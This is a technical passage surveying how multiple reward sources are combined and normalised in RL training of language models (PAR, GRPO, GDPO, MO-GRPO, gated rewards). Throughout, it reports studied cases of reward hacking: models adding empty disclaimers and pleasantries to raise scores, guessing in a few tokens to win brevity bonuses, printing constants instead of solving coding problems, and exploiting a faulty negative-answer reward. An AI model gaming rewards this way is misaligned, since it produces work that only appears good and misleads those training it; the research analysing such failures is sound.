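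The baseline learned to exploit both rewards at once. When a user asked for hot dog toppings other than ketchup or mustard, it named none, wished the user a great day with a smiley face, and added that it was not a doctor. The friendly phrases raised its helpfulness score, and the disclaimers raised its harmlessness score. The model trained with the transformation suggested onions and garlic powder.

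The baseline weighted the two sources equally, so the experiment does not test whether doubling the weight on harmlessness would have worked as well. The fixed threshold is also hard to reconcile with the earlier result on prompt-specific references. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider a single empirically chosen threshold more principled and scalable, but they trained their reward models on pairwise preferences too, so a score of 0 may not mean the same thing on different prompts.

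### Bounds on both sides

Log-sigmoid scores can never exceed 0, but they can fall without limit. The method in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, called Preference as Reward (PAR), leaves out the logarithm and so has bounds on both sides:

reward = the average of σ(r − r^ref) over several reference responses

The paper recommends that a reward curve be bounded, and that it rise quickly at first and then level off. Bounds help because very large rewards destabilize PPO's critic, a second network that predicts future rewards, and its errors then pass into the policy updates. The sigmoid rises quickly at first because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so r − r^ref is initially near 0, where the sigmoid is steepest.

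The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and a single reward model. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged the results after one pass through the data. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
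| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score badly degraded the model. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it strung technical words together into nonsense. In another run, a policy trained on raw scores praised Caribbean beaches at length when the user had asked it to compare the price of a trip there with one to Las Vegas.

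Clipping was no better, probably because its bounds moved with the running mean of the policy's scores, so the upper bound rose as the scores did. In a separate test with fixed upper bounds, setting them lower reduced reward hacking.

PAR clearly beat the log-sigmoid on AlpacaEval, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a lower bound. The log-sigmoid used the 85th percentile of reference scores, while PAR compared each response directly with sampled references. Both methods also used a KL weight of 0.005, but the sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, so the KL penalty was at least four times as strong relative to the reward under PAR as under raw scores. In the paper's tests, raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate when training on raw scores, so some of PAR's advantage may come from the stronger penalty. Wang and colleagues, in contrast, compared policies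 at similar distances from the starting model.

Another result supports limiting high scores in particular. The reward model's estimated preferences matched DeepSeek-V3's judgements reasonably well up to a probability of about 0.8, but less well above it. That probability corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference, where the sigmoid still has about 64% of its maximum slope, so PAR discourages gains in the unreliable range only gradually.

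PAR mainly made the timing of when to stop training less important. In further experiments with human preference data, PPO on raw scores collapsed with Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while PAR kept working. Neither collapsed with Qwen3-4B. According to the paper, PAR did little to improve a run's best checkpoint. It also made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic. Llama 3.1 8B's final win rate under GRPO was about 62% with PAR and 52% with raw scores, but Qwen3-4B did slightly better with raw scores, at 84% against 81%.

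### What a lower bound does to a sum

PAR was tested with one reward model. When scores from several sources are added, a lower bound on each score limits how far one bad score can reduce the sum. The table shows each rule applied to A, B and two further responses. Scores are relative to the reference, with helpfulness listed first. The Inada column uses the chosen settings for both sources.

| Response | Raw sum | Log-sigmoid sum | Inada sum | Sigmoid sum | Sigmoid product |
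|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 6, −2 | 4.0 | −2.13 | −2.05 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| B: 1.5, 1.5 | 3.0 | −0.40 | 1.83 | 1.64 | 0.67 |
| C: 6, −10 | −4.0 | −10.00 | −18.05 | 1.00 | 0.00005 |
| D: −0.1, −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.49 | −0.40 | 0.95 | 0.23 |

All four transformed rules rank B above A. But the sigmoid sum also ranks C, which is very helpful and extremely harmful, above D, which is slightly below the reference on both sources. Even the raw sum ranks D above C. Under the sigmoid sum, falling below the reference on harmlessness lowers the total by at most 0.5, however far the response falls, and C's helpfulness makes up for that loss.

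Leaving a reward source unbounded below prevents this kind of compensation but makes training more vulnerable to scoring errors. If a harmlessness model wrongly gives one response a score of −100, that score dominates the advantages under the log-sigmoid and Inada sums, as the style score of −1,000 did in the hand-computed example.

Multiplying the sigmoids still ranks C last. The product is the exponential of the log-sigmoid sum, so it ranks single responses in the same order, but it stays between 0 and 1 even when a score is extremely low.

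OpenAI used a product of this kind for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward of h × s for safety-related prompts, where helpfulness h and safety s each range from 0 to 1. A response with a severe violation has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A refusal can still get a high reward if it offers useful alternatives, because h also counts such help.

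The product allows trade-offs between these extremes. Suppose a detailed answer with a borderline violation gets h = 0.9 and s = 0.3, a bare refusal gets h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a refusal with good alternatives gets h = 0.5 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0.27, 0.10 and 0.50. A safe response earns the most, but the answer with the borderline violation still earns more than the bare refusal.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two otherwise matched models, one trained to decide when to refuse and one trained with the new method. The model trained with the new method was safer on prompts that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful. But the new method changed both the reward and the example answers used in an earlier stage of training, and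 neither model was trained on a sum of h and s, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from multiplying h and s.

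## Small bonuses under group normalisation

A developer can bound every source and still lose control of its influence, because the training algorithm may rescale the aggregate reward before using it. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which many developers use to train language models, rescales it separately for each prompt. The policy writes a group of G responses, and the aggregation rule gives each one a reward R_i. GRPO then computes the mean and the standard deviation σ of these G rewards and gives each response the advantage

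A_i = (R_i − mean) / (σ + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant, such as 0.000001, that prevents division by zero.

Normalisation keeps the order of the responses within a group, because it subtracts the same number from every reward and then divides by the same number. It does change how much one group counts relative to another. Unless all the rewards in a group tie, the advantages have a standard deviation of about 1, whether the rewards differed by ten points or by a hundredth of a point.

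### How the size of a bonus cancels out

Suppose an agent earns 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing, plus a bonus of λ times a score from 0 to 3. With λ = 0.1, the bonus never exceeds 0.3, so it looks negligible next to success. But suppose four attempts all fail and earn bonuses of λ × (0, 1, 2, 3). Their mean is 1.5λ and their standard deviation is 1.118λ. Ignoring ε, the advantages are

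−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34

for any positive λ, because λ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Cutting λ from 0.1 to 0.001 has almost no effect. The advantages shrink noticeably only when λ gets close to ε, and at λ = 0.000001 they are still about half as large. Some implementations divide by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation, which changes the values to ±1.16 and ±0.39, but λ still cancels.

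If the fourth attempt succeeds, the rewards at λ = 0.1 are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 10.3, and the advantages are −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and 1.73. One more point on the bonus score adds only 0.02 to the advantage, compared with 0.89 when all four attempts fail. The bonus therefore has about 40 times as much influence in groups without a success. Such groups are common on hard tasks: if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, four independent attempts all fail 66% of the time. Requiring the divisor to be at least 1, as DreamerV3 does, would keep the failed group's advantages between −0.15 and 0.15.

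### The Dark Room study

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a case where this effect ruined training. The title refers to the puzzle of why agents that minimise surprise don't stay in a dark room, where everything is predictable.

The agents were Qwen3 language models in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks carried out through text. An agent had up to 50 steps and earned 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step it also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The bonus was λ times the change in this score Φ_t, or λ(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}), with λ = 0.1. The intermediate scores cancel over an episode, so the bonuses add up to λ(Φ_T − Φ_0). This total lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so its magnitude is at most 1% of the reward for success.

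The bound limits the total change in the prediction score over an episode, but the training code treats every step as a separate sample. It computes the mean and standard deviation over all the steps of the four attempts, up to 200 values, so the divisor depends on the individual changes rather than their bounded total. A normalised value in a pool of n can be as large as (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for n = 4 but about 14 for n = 200. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction when all four attempts failed, compared with around 0.1 without the division.

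The paper's central proposition covers groups in which every attempt fails. Each total is then

R_i = C + λs_i − p_i

where C is the task reward that all the attempts share, s_i is the accumulated change in the prediction score, and p_i is a penalty for invalid actions. If λ times the standard deviation of s is much larger than both ε and the standard deviation of p, the advantage approaches (s_i − mean of s)/σ_s, which doesn't contain λ. If the penalties vary much more than the bonuses, λ again disappears, but this time because the bonus has almost no influence. Changing λ matters only between these extremes.

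Wang trained agents with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about 9.1 at λ = 0.03 and about 7.2 and 7.3 at the other two values, and every run finished with a success rate of 0% or 1%. This matches the proposition but doesn't by itself show that the bonus was responsible, because each invalid action also incurred a penalty of 0.1, which may have contributed to the spread. As evidence that the penalty wasn't the cause, Wang reports that runs with the penalty but no bonus never collapsed, and that the failed agents had become perfect predictors.

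In the main run with a 4-billion-parameter model, success peaked at 34.4% at training step 25, began to decline steadily around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. By the end, the agent predicted its observations perfectly, used all 50 steps in each episode and completed no tasks. Wang describes a feedback loop in which the amplified bonus draws the policy towards familiar, predictable states. The policy then succeeds less often, so more groups consist entirely of failures and the bonus gains more influence. Once predictions are perfect, the bonus stops varying, but by then the agent has no successes to learn from. Removing the division at that stage did not restore performance.

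The table shows the results when Wang changed the setup from the start. Each figure is the average of the last six validation scores, with a standard error of about 3.4 points.

| Training setup, 4-billion-parameter model | Final success |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the bonus | 1.0% |
| With the bonus, no division by σ | 51.6% |
| No bonus, no division by σ | 52.6% |
| With the bonus, dropping groups where every attempt fails | 39.6% |
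| Random bonus with the same variance | 23.4% |

Removing only the division prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that the division was a necessary part of the cause. The bonus still wasn't useful, because the run without it did equally well. The run with a random bonus didn't collapse, but it learned slowly, which shows that amplification is harmful even when the agent can't exploit the bonus.

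The problem can arise even when the task rewards in a group aren't exactly tied. WebShop, a simulated shopping task, gives partial credit between 0 and 1. In the smaller version, the run with the bonus did badly from the start, and in the larger version it matched the comparison run for about 60 steps before collapsing.

A bonus that stops varying early is less dangerous. When Wang rewarded agents for stating high confidence, the scores soon saturated and final success was 49.5%, the same as without a bonus. Under GRPO, the risk therefore depends less on a bonus's size than on whether it still varies within groups while the task reward barely does. Most setups had only one run, and the models were small, so the exact success rates are less certain than the cancellation, which follows from the formula.

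### Different totals with the same advantage

The division can also hide differences that a developer wants to keep. In Liu and colleagues' example, two pass-or-fail sources score two responses. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, using the standard deviation that divides by G − 1. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages because doubling the gap also doubles σ, just as with λ. Totals of 1 and 2 give the same advantages too. Liu and colleagues argue that a response that passes both checks should get a stronger update than one that passes only one.

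Their method, GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), normalises each source before adding them. For source k and response i in a group, it calculates

A_k,i = (r_k,i − mean of r_k) / σ_k

and then adds up the results, with a weight for each source:

A_i = w_1 A_1,i + ... + w_K A_K,i

When the two responses differ on only one source, the advantages are still ±0.71. When one response passes both checks and the other passes neither, each source contributes ±0.71 and the total is ±1.41.

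The last step subtracts the mean of A_i over the whole batch of prompts and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Without it, the advantages would grow with the number of sources, since the sum of K uncorrelated sources, each with variance 1, has a standard deviation of √K. The step rescales every group by the same factor, so one group's advantages can still be twice as large as another's. When Liu and colleagues left it out, training sometimes failed to converge. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a different normaliser based on the correlations between sources, but using it in this step only multiplies all of GDPO's advantages by a common factor.

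Separate normalisation also helps when sources vary in opposite directions. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that negative covariance between sources can shrink the pooled standard deviation and magnify small differences. This happens with X, Y and Z from the hand-computed example. Their sums are 1.10, 1.00 and 1.05, which GRPO turns into advantages of 1.22, −1.22 and 0. Normalising each source first gives totals of 0.09, −0.16 and 0.07, which better reflect how closely matched the responses are.

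*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to continuous scores for the correctness, coverage and writing quality of image captions. It proves that GRPO can't distinguish captions with the same total score. GDPO also returns a single number, which within a group is a weighted sum where source k has weight w_k/σ_k, so it can also give different captions the same value. Liu and colleagues find that GDPO can produce more distinct advantages than the other methods they compare, but more distinctions aren't necessarily better.

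### What separate normalisation does to a rare failure

For a pass-or-fail source that a fraction p of the group passes, σ is √(p(1 − p)), so the gap between passing and failing becomes 1/√(p(1 − p)) after normalisation. The gap is 2 when half the responses pass and 4.1 when 15 out of 16 do.

Suppose correctness and format are normalised separately in a group of 16 responses, where 8 are correct and 15 have the right format. The one badly formatted response is correct. It scores +1 for correctness and −3.87 for format, for a total of −2.87. A wrong but well-formatted response scores −1 and +0.26, which sum to −0.74. If the raw rewards were simply added, both responses would earn 1 point and get equal advantages. Separate normalisation instead penalises the correct response almost four times as heavily as the wrong one.

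The constant ε doesn't prevent this. If every response passes, the normalised scores are all zero, but a single failure raises σ to 0.24, far above any usual ε.

Separate normalisation also cancels λ in every group if the developer multiplies the bonus by λ before normalising it. The next table uses the same four attempts as before, with bonuses of 0.1 × (0, 1, 2, 3). It shows how much one more point on the bonus score changes the advantage, and how much success changes it, before GDPO's batch step.

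| Method | Bonus point, all four fail | Bonus point, fourth succeeds | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.89 | 0.02 | 2.26 |
| No division by σ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Separate normalisation | 0.89 | 0.89 | 2.31 |
| Separate normalisation, then a weight of 0.1 on the bonus | 0.09 | 0.09 | 2.31 |

To keep a bonus small, the developer has to apply its weight after normalisation. Wang did this in two runs with the prediction bonus. Neither run collapsed, but on a final test of 140 games they succeeded 27.9% and 32.1% of the time, less than comparable runs without the bonus.

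### GDPO's results

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. The format reward is 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3. The table shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a function-calling benchmark, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO, no division by σ | 29.3% | 0% |
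| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With 3 billion parameters, GDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

The third row seems to contradict Wang's result, because removing the division stopped the model from learning the format at all. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but the unequal reward ranges suggest another explanation. When half the responses in a group pass the format check and all have the same correctness score, the advantages without division are ±0.5. When a group is split evenly between correctness scores of −3 and 3, they are ±3. Division makes both ±1, so the reward with the smaller range has much more influence whenever the other doesn't vary. This may have helped the models learn the format, as the developers wanted. The same effect harmed Wang's agents because they could improve their predictions without completing tasks.

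For mathematics, both rewards were either 0 or 1. One was given for a correct final answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, before training, after GRPO and after GDPO, in that order.

| Model | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 23.1%, 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
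| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 50.2%, 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 54.6%, 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one. The clearer advantage on length fits the calculation above. After about 100 training steps, nearly all responses met the limit, so separate normalisation would penalise a rare overlong response heavily.

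The programming experiments used a reward for the share of tests passed and a length reward, and some runs added a third reward for code that executes without errors. With two rewards, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. With three, the two methods passed about the same share, but GDPO produced fewer errors and fewer overlong responses. Adding the third reward lowered GDPO's pass rate on every benchmark, by up to 3.3 points, while GRPO's rose on three of the four. A likely reason for GDPO's drop is that each additional equally weighted reward reduces the share of the advantage that depends on passing tests.

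### When weights fail and a gate works

Equal variance doesn't make rewards equally easy to earn. In the mathematics runs, both methods almost maximised the length reward within 100 steps, and correctness fell during that time. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 with the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong AIME responses changed by at most 1.3 points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it.

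Their explanation is that the model optimises the easier reward first, whatever the weights. Under GRPO, the cancellation may also contribute, because the weight on length cancels, just as λ did, when every answer in a group is wrong. It is unclear how often this happened, since training also used dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose responses all score alike.

A gate avoids both problems. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, so a short correct answer scored 2, a long correct one scored 1 and any wrong answer scored 0. If all the answers in a group are wrong, they now tie, and training does not favour the shorter ones. Gating raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, and GRPO's from 50.2% to 53.3%. GDPO's accuracy changed by less than two points on the other four benchmarks. The weights also had more predictable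 effects, and lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the number of long responses.

The gate raised the share of overlong AIME responses from 0.2% to 12.3% under GDPO and from 2.1% to 29.2% under GRPO, partly because a wrong answer no longer loses reward for being long.

Without a gate, a high score on one source can still make up for a failure on another, as in any sum. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training agents for caregivers, objects that GDPO can give a positive advantage to a response that violates a safety rule. For example, if one of ten responses breaks the rule, that response's normalised safety score is −3. A score of +1 on each of four other sources would bring its total to +1, so training would make the violation more likely.

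### Equal influence in any unit

*MO-GRPO* uses the same separate normalisation without the batch step, and proves how it changes each source's correlation with the advantage. Under GRPO, when sources are uncorrelated, source i has a correlation of σ_i/σ with the advantage, where σ is the standard deviation of the sum. The square of this correlation is the source's share of the variance. For two sources with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. After separate normalisation, each of K uncorrelated sources has a correlation of 1/√K whatever its units, which is 0.71 for two sources. The proofs assume very large groups, but the method also worked in translation experiments with two to six responses per group.

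Those experiments scored translations into Japanese on accuracy and readability. Readability scores varied more, and GRPO raised them but lowered accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese, and one of its English outputs received a readability score of 0.99. A separate language model preferred the GRPO-trained model's translations to the original model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with MO-GRPO.

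The main fault was that the readability reward gave high scores to text in the wrong language. In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of outputs after GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO were not in Chinese. When the researchers added a large penalty for the wrong language, these rates fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the two methods' win rates were much closer, at 71.5% and 74.0%. Separate normalisation had limited the damage from the faulty reward, but it was much less necessary once the penalty was added.

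In *Two is better than one*, self-certainty, which varied more than the voting score, dominated it when the two rewards were added before normalising. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way fell from a peak of 69.4% on a benchmark of school mathematics problems to 46.5% by step 280. Normalising each reward before adding them gave a peak of 73.0% and a score of 67.2% at step 280. Both versions also penalised the few tokens most responsible for making the policy too predictable. Without this penalty, even the separately normalised version fell to 1.1% by step 340, so separate normalisation did not prevent collapse by itself.

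### Noise in learned rewards

A source may vary little because the responses really are about equally good. If the scores come from a reward model, the small differences that remain may be mostly error, and normalisation magnifies them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each score as the true quality f plus independent noise with variance τ². Noise then makes up a fraction

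τ² / (Var(f) + τ²)

of the variance in the group. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1, noise accounts for 1% of the variance. If it has a standard deviation of 0.05, noise accounts for 80%. GRPO gives both groups the same total variance, so the second group pushes the policy as hard as the first, mostly in random directions. Without the division, its advantages would be about a ninth as large.

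They tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary user requests with a reward model. As the noise explanation predicts, removing the division raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its win rate on a set of creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. The explanation also predicts the result in mathematics, where the reward was an exact check of 0 or 1 and removing the division made little difference.

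Their main method multiplies the quality score by a measure of how much a response differs from the others in its group, partly to avoid having to match the two scales. With this method, removing the division raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 51.6% to 55.2%. The creative writing result fell from 69.7% to 68.8%, a change within the margin of error.

This test had one normaliser for the whole reward. Separate normalisation increases the risk in one respect, because a source that is almost pure noise in some group still gets a full share of that group's advantage, even when another source varies reliably. But equalising can reduce noise too. In a simulated choice among 50 actions, *MO-GRPO* used three sources that reported roughly the same underlying value, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. Under GRPO, the policy followed the noisiest source because that source varied most, and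 learned the others slowly or not at all. Equalising the variances reduced the noisiest source's influence and led to a better policy sooner. So whether equalising helps depends on whether the noisy source varies more or less than the others, and a developer can't tell from the variance alone how much of it is noise.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called GOPO that replaces each response's score with its rank within the group. The stated reason is that reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, so only the order of their scores is reliable. Using ranks protects training from a single extremely high score, but it enlarges the differences between near-ties. Rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 5 would become evenly spaced values such as −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1, although the first three responses may differ only by noise.

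### Choosing a fixed scale

If correctness ranges from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1 only because of how someone happened to write the two checks, equalising the ranges corrects a mistake. But if the developer chose those ranges to make correctness matter more, equalising removes that priority, and the developer has to restore it with weights. *MO-GRPO* lists this among its limitations, and warns that equal weights are a poor choice when some reward models are less reliable than others. Differences between prompts are harder to restore, because a fixed weight scales groups with large real differences and groups with trivial ones by the same factor.

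Rescaling each source by a constant keeps those differences. *MO-GRPO* reports an additional translation experiment that estimated each source's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and used these values for every group. The units no longer mattered, but a group with small differences kept small advantages. Like the MO-GRPO method, this version did not show reward hacking, and it performed only slightly worse. The paper concludes that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. However, the constants have to suit the data. The statistics differed between types of text, and the paper reports that this made learning unstable.

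## Correctness with a bonus for brevity

Two rewards on the same scale can still differ in how easy they are to earn. Any model can write a short answer, but a correct one may take a long calculation. Li and colleagues proved that training with a wide class of aggregation rules ends up favouring the easier reward. They then tested about a dozen methods on the same mathematics problems.

### An easy source and a hard one

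The proof uses a model with one prompt and two pass-or-fail reward sources. The primary source rewards what the developer mainly wants, such as correctness, and the auxiliary source rewards an extra, such as brevity. The policy chooses to idle, guess or solve. The table shows how often each action leads to each result.

| Action | Correct and short | Correct but long | Short but wrong | Neither |
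|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Guess | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Solve | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Here η is the chance that a guess or a solution satisfies both sources, and ρ is the chance that solving gives a correct answer in the remaining cases.

Under a symmetric rule f, a correct long answer earns the same as a short wrong one, so f(1,0) = f(0,1). Guessing and solving both earn f(1,1) with probability η, and that part cancels. The rest of the time, guessing always earns f(0,1), while solving earns the same amount only with probability ρ and f(0,0) otherwise. Guessing therefore has the higher expected reward, by

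(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

Suppose η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and the rewards are simply added. Guessing then earns 1.10 on average and solving earns 1.01, a gap of 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 in favor of guessing, even though solving gives a correct answer 91% of the time and guessing only 10%.

The first theorem states that GRPO then drives the probability of guessing to 1 from any starting policy. It requires that η and ρ are below 1, that passing one source earns more than passing none, and that passing another never lowers the reward. The proof follows the average update at each step and ignores sampling noise.

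Training can appear to be working at first. Suppose the policy idles 50% of the time, guesses 5% and solves 45%. The average reward is about 0.51, so guessing and solving both have positive advantages, and solving gains faster because the policy tries it nine times as often. Once idling disappears, the average reward lies between 1.01 and 1.10. Solving now earns less than the average and guessing earns more, so training replaces solving with guessing. In the paper's calculation from this start, guessing reaches 99% after 10,235 updates. Other settings take about a million updates, so a real run might end before guessing takes over.

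Whether this counts as multi-reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. If the developer values correctness at w_P and brevity at w_A, solving is better than guessing when ρw_P > w_A. With w_P = 0.9 and w_A = 0.1, solving is worth 0.83 and guessing 0.19. A developer who values correctness and brevity equally should prefer guessing, and for that developer the policy that maximizes the sum is the right one.

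The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, which normalises each source separately. In the same model with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO always moves to guessing when η is below 0.18. Above that value, the outcome depends on the starting policy.

### The brevity test

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard problems from Big-Math, a collection of math questions. Each run lasted 500 steps, with at most 512 tokens per response. The brevity reward was 1 for any response under 200 tokens. The table gives results for the larger model on 1,498 held-out problems. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four sampled answers is correct.

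| Training reward | Pass@4 | Mean length in tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

The untrained model's answers averaged close to the length limit, so the limit probably cut off many of them, which would help explain its low score. After training on any of the four rules without a gate, the model wrote only a final answer. For example, when asked for the remainder of 46^925 divided by 21, the smaller model trained on the sum used eight tokens and gave 1 instead of the correct answer, 4.

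The smaller model's results followed the same pattern. Its pass@4 was 0.481 with correctness alone, 0.138 with the sum and 0.453 with the gate.

The log-sigmoid sum from the helpfulness and harmlessness experiments can't help here. With pass-or-fail sources, each of its terms takes only two values, so after group normalisation it gives the same advantages as the plain sum. A KL penalty didn't help either, since the model still collapsed with a weight of 0.01 and barely learned with a weight of 1.

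### Wrong optimum or failed search

A rule can fail because its best policy is bad or because training never finds that policy. We can tell these apart by using the reported rates to score several of the trained 4-billion-parameter models under each rule.

| Policy | Score under the sum | Under the 0.9/0.1 sum | Under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the rule in the column | 1.21 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
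| Trained on correctness only | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Trained with the gate | 1.14 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The model that guesses scores highest of the three under the plain sum, but under the 0.9/0.1 sum it scores far below a model that never received a brevity reward. So this run, like the one with the minimum, failed to maximize its own aggregate reward. Neither run fits the paper's definition of multi-reward hacking, which concerns the policy with the highest aggregate reward.

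In another run, the model kept guessing even after the brevity bonus was removed. The bonus's weight started at 0.5 and fell whenever more than half of the responses were short. Once most responses were short, the weight reached zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The model still finished with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.222, while training with the same correctness reward from the original starting point reached 0.634. This is probably because the model never wrote out solutions that GRPO could reinforce.

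### Why the minimum fails too

The theorem requires that passing one source earns more reward than passing none. The minimum doesn't meet this condition because it gives a reward only when a response passes both. Under the minimum, guessing and solving in the model each earn 1 with probability η, so their expected rewards are equal even though one is correct 91% of the time and the other 10%.

This also explains the experiment. Before training, only 0.3% of the larger model's responses were both correct and short, so almost every response earned 0. A correct solution of 300 tokens earned no more than a wrong one, so the reward did not encourage the model to work through problems. The model could still earn a reward by guessing briefly, which succeeded about a fifth of the time. The gate also rewards long correct answers, so the model could learn to solve problems first and shorten its solutions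 later. For pass-or-fail sources, the geometric mean equals the minimum and would have the same problem.

### A faulty source and a source for speed

A second auxiliary source was deliberately faulty. It paid 1 for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems have one.

| Training reward | Pass@4, 1.7 billion parameters | Pass@4, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 |
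| Sum | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Gate | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the sum, nearly every answer became negative. The minimum gives a reward only on problems whose correct answer is negative. On the other 95%, every response gets 0, so answering with negative numbers doesn't lower the reward there, and it helps on the remaining 5%. The larger model learned to do this and gave negative answers 76% of the time. The smaller model did not, but it learned less than when rewarded for correctness alone.

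For programming, the researchers used problems whose human-written solution needs at least 10 milliseconds on a large input. One auxiliary reward was given to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs do. The other required a run time under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program achieved. With the 60-millisecond reward, the larger model's pass@4 was 0.593 when trained on correctness alone, 0.350 with the sum and 0.595 with the gate. With the 3-millisecond reward, it was 0.108 with the sum and 0.585 with the gate. Models trained on the sum learned to print a constant without reading the input.

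The gate modestly reduced average running time, from 486 to 434 milliseconds for the larger model's programs and from 359 to 307 for the smaller model's. The share of the smaller model's programs that were both correct and faster than the human solution did not rise.

### Why a safe weight stops being safe

Giving the faulty source a weight of 0.1 protected the larger model but not the smaller one. The researchers also tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost entirely negative answers.

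The three-action model suggests why size matters. The table gives the largest safe auxiliary weight, as a fraction of the primary weight, when no response can satisfy both sources. A value of 1 means any auxiliary weight below the primary weight is safe, and 0 means even a thousandth of the primary weight is too much.

| ρ | GRPO, starting mostly with solving | GRPO, starting mostly with guessing | No division by σ |
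|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.3 |

When a group contains no correct answer, normalisation cancels the auxiliary weight, and such groups are more common when ρ is low. After training on correctness alone, the smaller model answered 31% of problems correctly on a single attempt and the larger one 50%, so ρ was presumably lower for the smaller model. Any training set also mixes easy and hard problems, so one weight has to suit many values of ρ. The auxiliary source matters too, since the 0.9/0.1 weights that protected the larger model from the faulty source failed when the auxiliary source was brevity.

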